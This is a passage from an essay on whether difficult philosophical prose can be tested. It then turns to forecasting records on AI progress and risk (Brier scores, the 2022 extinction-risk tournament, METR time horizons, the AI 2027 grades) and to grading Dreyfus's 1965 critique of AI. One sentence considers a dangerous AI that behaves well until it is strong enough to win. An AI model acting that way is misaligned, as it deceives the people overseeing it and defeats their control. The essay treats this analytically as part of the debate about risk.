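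Shakeri calls this an interpretive mapping and denies that softmax literally is das Man. A mapping can be useful if it makes engineers notice what they take for granted. But Shakeri also calls AI's lack of care "genuinely explanatory", saying it explains why these systems cannot question their own goals. An explanation should give some reason to expect one result over another.

The comparison with softmax could be tested in the same way. Some language models use attention weights that need not add up to 1, and they work about as well as ordinary models. If Shakeri is right that the shared scale matters, these models should differ from ordinary ones in some way that a reader can specify in advance. If the comparison with das Man predicts no such difference, it explains nothing about how the models behave.

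## Clear prose and deliberately difficult prose

Some continental critics deliberately wrote difficult prose, which makes their diagnoses harder to test because readers must first understand them. Adorno, Heidegger and Butler all argued, in different ways, that ordinary language contains the assumptions a critic wants to examine. Their opponents, including most rationalists and many analytic philosophers, answer that nobody can correct a writer they do not understand.

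### Adorno and Heidegger on easy reading

Theodor Adorno, a leading member of the Frankfurt School, considered his difficult prose precise. In *Morality and style*, a short piece from *Minima Moralia* (1951), he complains that people find a text obscure when its author has chosen every word with care, but feel that they understand loose writing at once, because a vague phrase lets them read into it whatever they already think.

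Kent's colleagues had done this with "serious possibility", and his remedy was to define such phrases with numbers. Adorno distrusted definitions. In "The Essay as Form" (1958), he compares an essay's use of concepts to learning a language abroad without a dictionary, by meeting the same word thirty times in changing contexts. He admits that such a learner will make mistakes. He also rejects Descartes's rule of dividing every problem into as many parts as possible, which is roughly how Carlsmith arrived at his six premises.

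"Skoteinos" (Greek for "dark") is Adorno's 1963 essay on how to read Hegel. In it he argues that Descartes' demand for clear and distinct ideas assumes that the things we think about hold still, as triangles do. Social institutions often change, partly because people argue about them. In 1866, for example, an English judge defined marriage as the union for life of one man and one woman. Starting a discussion of same-sex marriage from that definition would have settled the debate in advance. But making this point doesn't require obscure prose, since campaigners could say plainly that the definition should change.

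Adorno also set limits on difficulty. In another piece from *Minima Moralia*, reprinted as *Theodor Adorno On Writing*, he tells writers to check that the main idea of every paragraph stands out, and to clear up any difficulty that comes only from complacency, because "The thicket is no sacred grove." He concedes that there is no obvious line between a compact style that suits a deep subject and pretentious sloppiness. He also attacks stock phrases, as George Orwell did in his 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language". *Stop making excuses for unclear writing*, by bigifftrue, quotes Orwell's essay in support of clarity.

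Heidegger went further in *Contributions to Philosophy*, which he wrote in the late 1930s and did not publish. He remarked there that making itself intelligible is suicide for philosophy. By "intelligible" he meant, roughly, equally accessible to anyone and expressed in terms of objects that people observe and represent. He thought philosophy had to escape those terms by giving old words new meanings. But if easy understanding is a sign of failure, a reader's confusion can never count against a text, and readers have no way to tell a profound book from an empty one.

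Mette Leonard Høeg's *In defence of obfuscation* (2023) makes the more modest claim that a precise writer sometimes has to reproduce the obscurity of the thing described. If a character can't tell whether he has forgiven a friend, a novelist would be inaccurate to give him a settled answer. But the novelist can still describe his confusion clearly, by writing "he does not know whether he has forgiven her."

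### Butler and the Bad Writing Contest

In 1998, the journal *Philosophy and Literature* awarded the philosopher and literary theorist Judith Butler first prize in its annual Bad Writing Contest. Denis Dutton, one of the contest's organisers, mocked Butler in the *Wall Street Journal* in early 1999. Butler replied in the *New York Times* on 20 March 1999, in an essay that *Notes on writing, common sense, gender* (2024) reprints. Birkenstein (2014), in *Rethinking the Bad Academic Writing of Judith Butler*, finds it hard to think of a writer whom critics have cited more prominently as an example of bad academic prose.

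Butler argues that common sense has often protected injustice, since many Americans once found it obvious that white people could own slaves and that women should not vote. Scholars who question common sense may therefore need language that disturbs it. One example is Adorno's sentence "Man is the ideology of dehumanization", which sounds like an empty paradox. Butler explains that humanists of Adorno's time used "man" for the individual considered apart from society, and that Adorno thought losing one's social context was itself dehumanization. Butler also quotes Marcuse's reply to people who ask a critic to talk like everyone else, which is that the critic would probably have used ordinary language in the first place if he could have.

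But Americans attacked both slavery and the all-male vote in plain language. After her arrest for voting in 1872, Susan B. Anthony pointed out that the Constitution made citizens of all "persons" born in the country, and asked whether women were persons. Her question used an ordinary word to expose an assumption about who it covered. Her point was clear, though a judge still fined her. Butler also uses plain English to explain Adorno, and in the definition of "hegemony" suggested for students, a dominance so entrenched that people take it for granted and even appear to consent to it.

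Butler's defence also fits the prize-winning sentence badly. The sentence summarises a book by the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. Roughly, it says that followers of the Marxist Louis Althusser thought capital shapes social relations in much the same way everywhere, whereas newer theorists think the powerful must keep re-establishing their power, so it can change over time. The sentence is shorthand for people who already know the debate, much like the jargon on LessWrong, and it does little to disturb common sense.

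Kriss, in *What's the point of words?*, accepts Butler's sentence as shorthand. He compares it to the manual for a machine that makes fuel pellets, which means nothing to a reader who has never heard of a discharge scraper. He concedes that the manufacturer wants as many people as possible to understand its manual, and he isn't sure Butler wants to be understood that widely. He still thinks the sentence is terrible because it is dull, and he finds Butler's recent book for general readers clear but just as dull. The sentence is a poor sample of the work that made Butler influential. It comes from an essay of just over two pages that has been cited 65 times, while one of Butler's major essays has been cited nearly 15,000 times.

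### Hanged, killed or died

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard made the classic case for clarity in a 1953 lecture, published as *On Philosophical Style*. He held that philosophy exists to clarify our most basic concepts, so an obscure style defeats its purpose, although he admitted that several great philosophers wrote badly. His best example compares ways of reporting the death of Major André, a British officer whom the Americans hanged as a spy in 1780. "He was hanged" states what happened, "he was killed" leaves out how, and "he died" leaves out whether anyone killed him. Blanshard jokes that Hegel would have said that a finite determination of infinity had been further determined by its own negation.

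Each version rules out less than the one before. If a firing squad had shot André, "hanged" would be false but "died" would still be true. A Hegelian could fairly reply that the last version has a different subject, which is what André's death has in common with the end of any finite thing. But the writer should then give readers some idea of what would make the new claim false.

Yudkowsky asks for something similar in "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", a 2007 essay in the Sequences. He imagines a professor who teaches that a certain novelist is "post-utopian" and that students can tell this from the "colonial alienation" in his books. The students learn to connect the two terms, but neither leads them to expect anything in particular when they open one of the novels. Yudkowsky's rule is that a belief should lead to specific expectations. This rule is harder to apply to interpretation than he suggests,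 because a good reading of a novel can also help people notice something on a page they have already read.

Rudolf Carnap, a logical positivist, applied a harsher test in 1931, when he denounced Heidegger for writing that "the nothing noths" (Stone, 2015, *The Politics of Clarity*). Carnap rewrote sentences in formal logic. "There is nothing in the cupboard" means only that no object is in the cupboard, so "nothing" doesn't name an object. If "nothing" always works this way, Heidegger's sentence has no subject. A defender might say that Heidegger was describing anxiety, in which familiar things lose their significance. That is probably close to what he meant, and it is the kind of plain paraphrase that critics of his prose want.

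In Epoché Magazine's *Objective Technicality and Analytic Philosophy* (2025), a first-year philosophy student protests that to demand clarity is to tell people how to begin before they have begun. This is true of Carnap, whose standards excluded metaphysics in advance, but much less true of a request for a paraphrase, since the writer can still choose any words a newcomer could follow.

### Gurus and shortcuts

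In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber offers a psychological explanation for how obscure writers can acquire great authority. Readers assume that a writer they trust has something worthwhile to say. If they can't find it, they may conclude that the thought is too deep for them and admire the writer even more. Their admiration encourages other people to trust the writer, and this can repeat until the writer's reputation far exceeds what the texts justify. Admiration is therefore weak evidence of depth when admirers have learned it from one another.

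Trusting an author is sometimes reasonable, however. Levy argues in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* that a reader's attitude can properly affect how good an argument seems. For example, a missing step in an accomplished mathematician's proof is probably easy to fill, while the same gap in a beginner's proof may be fatal. *All 20 "Rules for History of Philosophy"* also recommends patience with old texts, because they reach us only if earlier readers thought them worth preserving. But it says that this selection operated until the last century, so the argument gives little support to Adorno, Heidegger or Butler. Earlier readers may also have preserved some texts out of deference to gurus of their own.

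The journalist Jesse Singal recommends much less patience. In *Why It Is (Maybe) Safe To Conclude Some Legendary Thinkers Are Charlatans*, Singal (2025) says that he read a little Jacques Derrida, and perhaps some Lacan, as an undergraduate, got almost nothing from them, and is comfortable dismissing both. He relies on a post by the linguist Noam Chomsky from about 1995. Chomsky says that when he doesn't understand something in physics or mathematics, friends in the field can explain it at his level and he knows how to learn more, but that neither is true with Derrida and Lacan. Chomsky concludes that they have either made an advance deeper than quantum theory or done something else, which he doesn't spell out.

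This is a good reason not to read Derrida, since nobody can read everything and Chomsky is a capable reader with no obvious motive to lie. But Singal also concludes that these writers' work contains very little, and that conclusion needs more support. Other capable readers admire Derrida, and Singal gives no good reason to trust Chomsky over them. A Heideggerian could use the same shortcut to dismiss Yudkowsky after reading two blog posts. Chomsky's request for an explanation is more useful than his verdict, because anyone can try it on a particular term. "Hegemony" passes this test, thanks to Butler, while Lacan's calculation involving the square root of −1 would probably fail.

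Singal was responding to a quarrel that Matthew Adelstein, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, had started that November. Adelstein complained that five people reading a piece of continental philosophy might well count five different numbers of premises. But Carlsmith presented his own argument once with six premises and once with three, so counting is a poor test. It matters more whether readers agree on which claims support which, and even specialists disagreed about that for the "sharp left turn". Adelstein was also careless with his targets. RealClearBooks' *Literary Philosophy and Philosophical Literature* (2025) points out that he accuses Hegel, who wrote in German, of perverting the English language.

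### Long words and random sentences

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested how readers respond to needlessly difficult prose in a 2006 paper whose title begins "Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity". In the first of five experiments, 71 Stanford students read extracts from applicants' personal statements for graduate study in English literature. Some read the original wording, some read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every third noun, verb or adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and others read a version in which he had replaced all of them. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The average was 0.7 for the original, −0.2 for the partly altered version and −2.1 for the fully altered one.

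In another of these experiments, students read one of two translations of Descartes. Those with the easier translation judged the author more intelligent, whether or not they knew he was Descartes. This counts somewhat against Sperber, who might expect difficult prose to impress readers more when they know its author is famous. But the students were not disciples of Descartes and had no group of admirers to encourage them.

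Oppenheimer's last experiment fits Sperber's view better. Students whose page was faint because the printer was low on toner judged the author more favourably than students with a normal page did, seemingly because they made too much allowance for the bad printing. Readers who blame a translator or the depth of the subject might overcorrect in the same way, though Oppenheimer did not test this.

Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues (2015) studied how profound people find meaningless sentences. The sentences came from websites that combine fashionable words at random but grammatically, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first study, 280 Canadian undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, and about 27 percent of the students gave an average of 3 ("fairly profound") or higher. Students who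 did better on tests of vocabulary and reflective reasoning tended to give lower ratings.

Both papers show that readers' impressions are a poor guide to what a text contains. Oppenheimer's readers thought less of an applicant because of words taken from a thesaurus, and many of Pennycook's found depth in randomly generated sentences. Eriksson's readers also gave too much credit to a meaningless equation. But neither Oppenheimer nor Pennycook tests whether difficult philosophy is true or whether its difficulty is useful, because the long words were chosen to add nothing and the random sentences weren't written to express a thought. A better test of Adorno's claim would give one group a chapter of *Minima Moralia* and another a careful paraphrase, then compare how well each group finds the hidden assumptions in a new text.

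### Heidegger in plain words

Near the start of "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger writes that the essence of technology is nothing technological. A plain version might be that modern technology is defined by a way of seeing everything as a resource, not by any machine or technique.

The paraphrase removes an ambiguity in Heidegger's claim that the essence of technology is not itself technological. He introduces the claim by observing that whatever makes every tree a tree is not itself another tree. This is true but trivial, since the same holds for any kind of object. The plain version makes a much stronger claim, that a particular way of seeing lies behind the machines. A reader who accepts the original because of the tree example may not notice that the example does not support this stronger claim, so the paraphrase serves readers better.

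The paraphrase also loses part of Heidegger's meaning, because "a way of seeing" suggests an attitude that people could drop like an opinion while the river stays as it was. Heidegger thinks the river already shows up as a source of power before anyone forms an opinion about it. The defenders of difficulty are right about ordinary words here, since ordinary English makes it natural to separate observer from object, and the paraphrase brings in this division even though Heidegger wanted to question it.

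But another plain sentence can fix the problem: "To people who grew up with electricity, a river shows up as a source of power, whatever they think about it." This is longer and less memorable, and some readers may need the strange original to notice that they had assumed anything, which is a good reason to read Heidegger as well as a summary. Kriss makes a similar case for philosophical language when he contrasts the Rhine of Hölderlin's poetry with the Rhine that engineers dam.

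### Bostrom's cleverer brains

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes, "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." He is explaining why humans dominate the planet, and he goes on to argue that machines with better brains than ours could also become very powerful. The sentence is simple, but it contains a theory that is easy to miss.

Bostrom's claim that humans have "cleverer" brains treats brains like muscles and claws, as equipment that an animal can have more or less of. In his account, this advantage led people to develop language, technology and complex societies, and each generation built on the work of the last. Adorno's complaint about loose writing also applies, because readers can take "cleverer" to mean good at exams, cunning or wise, and agree with the claim for different reasons.

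The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture a much larger role in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people survive mainly on knowledge that has accumulated over many generations and that no individual could work out alone. One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. There was nothing wrong with the explorers' brains, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had inherited, and they ate nardoo, a local fern, without the full preparation that makes it safe.

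If Henrich is right, a machine cleverer than any single person would not yet have the advantage over humanity that humanity has over gorillas, because it would face the accumulated knowledge and cooperation of a whole civilisation. The danger remains, because language models learn from that civilisation's writing, and thousands of copies of one model could work together and share what they discover. But the argument then needs premises about how many machines there would be and how well they would cooperate. A reader who simply agreed that humans have cleverer brains than gorillas might not notice that these premises were missing.

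## Forecasting records as a test of arguments about AI

Readers who have identified every premise in an argument about AI may still be unable to judge those premises. They can look instead at how well the people who make such arguments have predicted events. Garfinkel did this with Yudkowsky's old predictions, but he picked the examples himself. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers set the questions in advance and score every answer.

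### Calibration and the squared error

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecaster's credences imply. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, it rains about 70 percent of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

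In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that penalises both faults. In its simplest form, the *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The person who always says 30 percent averages 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent.

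Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If your credence is *q* and you report *p*, you should expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part does not depend on what you report, and the first is zero only if you report your actual credence. If you think rain has a 70 percent chance, your expected score is 0.21 if you report 70 percent and 0.30 if you report 100 percent. Without the squaring, those scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so exaggerating would lower your expected score.

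Even a calibrated forecaster scores poorly on hard questions, so *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plots the scores of Metaculus predictions beside the scores that perfectly calibrated forecasters would expect.

The rule can penalize forecasters severely. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, superforecasters (people selected for high measured accuracy on short-range questions) had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their scores were (1 − 0.023)² and (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

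Unlikely things sometimes happen, so one result can't show that either forecast was unreasonable in 2022. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters, at 2.3 percent, would have scored better by about 0.007. Because it succeeded, the experts, at 8.6 percent, scored better by about 0.12, some 17 times as much. Over a long series of such questions, forecasts of 8.6 percent would score better than forecasts of 2.3 percent if the unlikely outcome occurred more than about once in 18 times.

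### Four months of paid argument

Both Olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters make up about 1.5 percent of a group of interested volunteers, and that their combined forecasts had about a quarter less error than those of regular forecasters. It also warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems.

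*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and the organisers later merged the two kinds of group for a second round of debate. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

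The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

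Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument "neither side materially moved the other's views". They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence for the second explanation, they cite the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

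The extreme long-range forecasts have a more innocent explanation. Anyone who expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. This does not explain as well why forecasters would overestimate other people's worry.

Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One recalled waiting over a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and having forgotten the question by the time they came. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups may therefore partly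 reflect how much time their members had already spent around these arguments.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, which is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap on AI.

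### The first 38 answers

By the time of the institute's 2025 review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three tests of language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the results that occurred. The superforecasters had assigned them 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent.

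These three results and the Olympiad favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying their likelihood ratios. Multiplying them assumes the results are independent. All four depend on how fast the same kind of system improved, so someone who misjudged that once would miss all four.

Participants overestimated at least one technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

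Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. This is a problem for anyone who offers a detailed theory of AI as a reason to trust their forecasts, because the trend rule requires no theory.

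The review also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about extinction and other long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants held similar views about 2100 to the least accurate quarter. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the review could have missed a modest connection, but neither camp can use these results to claim that better forecasters agree with its position.

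### Forecasts overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys regularly over three years. According to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's early reporting contained an error about one question, which asked how panellists would later judge AI's progress rather than how much progress there would be. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, published an explanation of the error, and the institute revised its report.

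In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. This is METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

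The same survey suggests that superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. Their median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. They had also raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had since 2025. They may not be the same people who took part in 2022, but events seem to have changed superforecasters' views, which argument had not done.

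Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores a wider range of forecasts, including his own as a member of the panel. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He finds that the leaders of AI companies forecast fairly well and were only a little too optimistic, although they have an obvious commercial reason to promise rapid progress.

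Todd thinks many of his errors came from expecting progress to slow towards its pace before 2024. As with the tournament's AI questions, one mistaken assumption can cause many misses. Some forecasters overestimated progress instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent.

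### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario cannot be given a Brier score in the ordinary way because its events have no probabilities attached. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say in *AI 2027* (2025) that they aimed for predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only the year they thought most likely for AGI, and their median dates were later. Two of them therefore graded the scenario by how quickly the world had progressed through the developments it described for 2025.

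In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on numerical measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the AI 2027 scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, well below the predicted 85 percent. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75 percent.

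These grades depend on the graders' own choices. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually would have given 75 percent in February too, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. On time horizons, progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of their original model, but only two-thirds as fast as the curve they had mistakenly shared as a picture of their forecast. They published both figures and a spreadsheet of every prediction, so a sceptic can choose different weights.

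The forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026 because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026), published on 10 November, reported that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. All of the forecasters now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

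The 1.7 figure is an inference from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be nearer 1.2. If 1.7 is right, AI development has caught up with the story on this measure, but the team's forecasting model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. That miss would be about as large as the superforecasters' on the Olympiad.

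On 20 November, METR reported in its own update that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers. Models still do worse than people on work that depends more on judgement, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

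The 27 hours are close to a forecast Cotra made in January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one model had scored about 12 hours, she thought this much too conservative. METR has since moved to harder tasks, so nobody can say exactly how accurate her January forecast was.

Two analyses from the same month disagree about how much such numbers show. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler finds that different assumptions change the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is only about four months of progress. Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data on work inside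 OpenAI, he calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate by a factor of 33 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. At METR's rate, AI's performance on real work would be a year and a half behind the tests, and Naam finds the gap widening. A forecaster can therefore predict benchmark results accurately and still be wrong about what AI does in an office.

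### From short questions to extinction

Citing a forecaster's record in support of an extinction estimate relies on a further warrant, roughly that people who are accurate about the next few years are also accurate about the end of the century. The backing for this warrant is poor. The 2025 review looked for a connection between the two and found none. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that several forecasters with outstanding recent records put AI risk above the superforecasters' average, but acknowledged that the sample was very small and that the commenter's own views might have influenced it.

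Waiting to see whether AI causes extinction will not provide much evidence either. If it does, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 3 percent chance gives survival a 97 percent chance, and someone who says 0.38 percent gives survival 99.62 percent. If people are still alive in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate will be 99.62 divided by 97, or about 1.03, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

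Part of the argument for extinction can be tested sooner. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are directly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, that advanced planning systems will become possible by 2070. Raising his credence in that premise alone from 65 to 95 percent would raise his overall estimate from about 5 to 7.5 percent. Faster progress might also affect the later premises by leaving less time to make such systems safe, but benchmark scores don't measure the size of that effect.

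In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. Events up to 2030 will show how fast AI progressed, and a panellist who accepts these figures would then know which one to use. But the 10 percent is a judgement about what very capable machines would do, and no forecast of how soon they arrive has tested that judgement.

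Both camps in the 2022 tournament had agreed to have their probability estimates scored, and many of the superforecasters had built their reputations on such scores. The two camps could therefore agree on how to judge forecasts after the event, but they still had no shared way to weigh arguments beforehand. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those results will fit both views. Scoring might have brought the camps closer if they had expected different things in the near future.

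The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, their squared errors will be about 0.98 and 0.83, and there will be more evidence in favour of the experts' views on the speed of AI progress. The two camps could still disagree about whether people would be able to control AGI.

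## Scoring a diagnosis or a warning as a prediction

Someone has to work out what a diagnosis implies about the future before it can be entered in a forecasting tournament. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) does this for five well-known texts, including an early attack on AI research by Hubert Dreyfus.

### Grading "Alchemy"

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, described how research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had stalled after quick early successes. Dreyfus's explanation drew heavily on phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. Programs checked possibilities one at a time, which he called "counting out", whereas people start by noticing what matters. A chess player sees that a rook is undefended and only then calculates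 what to do about it. People can also pick out what is essential in a problem, and they tolerate ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the occasion requires. Dreyfus argued that digital computers could do none of these things.

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if some observation could show it is false. They sort predictions into four types: dated forecasts, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans, and general claims about the field, such as that a whole approach cannot work. They also record what each prediction rests on, such as a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement.

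Graders usually have to restate a philosophical text as a prediction before they can score it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine could match a human mind, and the graders extract from this only the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They accept that an author may reject the restated version, and they warn against broadening a disliked argument or narrowing a favoured one.

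"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" classifies Dreyfus's report as a general claim about the field, based on comparison, philosophical argument and the judgement of a non-expert. It credits him with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, with seeing a cycle in which success led to lofty claims and then to disappointment, and with identifying ambiguity and context as serious obstacles. It concludes that he was often right "for the right reasons". The experts who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference had far better credentials than Dreyfus, but they were badly wrong in thinking that ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language in one summer.

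The graders fault Dreyfus for setting the limits of computers too firmly. He wrote that the boundary "may be near", and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014, computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages understandably. The graders could have been harsher, because twenty pages after "may be near" he wrote that current difficulties suggest the boundary *is* near.

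They picked and marked Dreyfus's claims themselves, but took more care over another of their five cases, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They split his forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true 42 percent of the time, whereas an investigation that Kurzweil commissioned had counted 102 out of 108 as correct. The five cases were also chosen from famous predictions, and an outsider's attack on a field is more likely to become famous if it turns out to be right. Dreyfus's case therefore shows that an outsider can be right when experts are wrong, but not how often this happens.

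### The critic who always says "never"

Armstrong also posted the case on LessWrong, as *AI prediction case study 2*. One commenter called Dreyfus a "professional naysayer" and compared him to a stopped clock. The commenter described a machine learning class exercise in sorting people into two groups, A and B, where about 75 percent belonged to A. A program that always answers "A" is right about 75 percent of the time without learning anything about the people it sorts. On this view, a critic who always says "never" is like that program, and forecasters can't improve their methods by studying him.

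Armstrong replied that the paper had given correct explanations when most experts disagreed. He asked what method would have let those experts recognise that it was right.

The commenters also disagreed about whether "never" can be tested. One said it can't, and suggested asking about fixed periods instead. Another answered that a single counterexample refutes it, as aeroplanes refuted Lord Kelvin. A third pointed out that no number of failures can prove "never" true.

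The complaint about constant answers is sound. Suppose a critic answers "no" when asked whether AI will achieve each of 20 hard tasks, and AI achieves 2 of them in the first decade and 12 more in the second. The critic is right about 90 percent of the tasks after ten years and 30 percent after twenty, even though the critic's knowledge hasn't changed.

But the 1965 paper makes different predictions for four areas of intelligent activity. Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks, such as checkers or reading a typed page. He thought they could handle complex formal tasks, such as chess and go, only to a small extent, and he called everyday informal activities, such as understanding natural language, "totally intractable". His table would have been more useful to a forecaster in 1965 than a blanket prediction of failure, because it showed which kinds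 of project to bet on for the next two decades.

Critics who give no deadline are harder to grade. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines Zitron, a present-day AI sceptic who implied that the businesses of Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying. Luu points to the companies' growth, such as the 17 percent rise in Microsoft's revenue in 2025, but admits that somebody could still say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet.

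### The grades in December 2026

Time has changed the marks considerably since 2014, and it helps to grade the paper's claims separately.

| Claim in the 1965 paper | By 1985 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will keep improving at simple formal tasks | Right | Right |
| They will make only slight progress at chess and go | Mixed: one chess program had reached master level, but go programs were weak | Wrong |
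| They cannot handle natural language, riddles or distorted patterns | Mostly right | Wrong |
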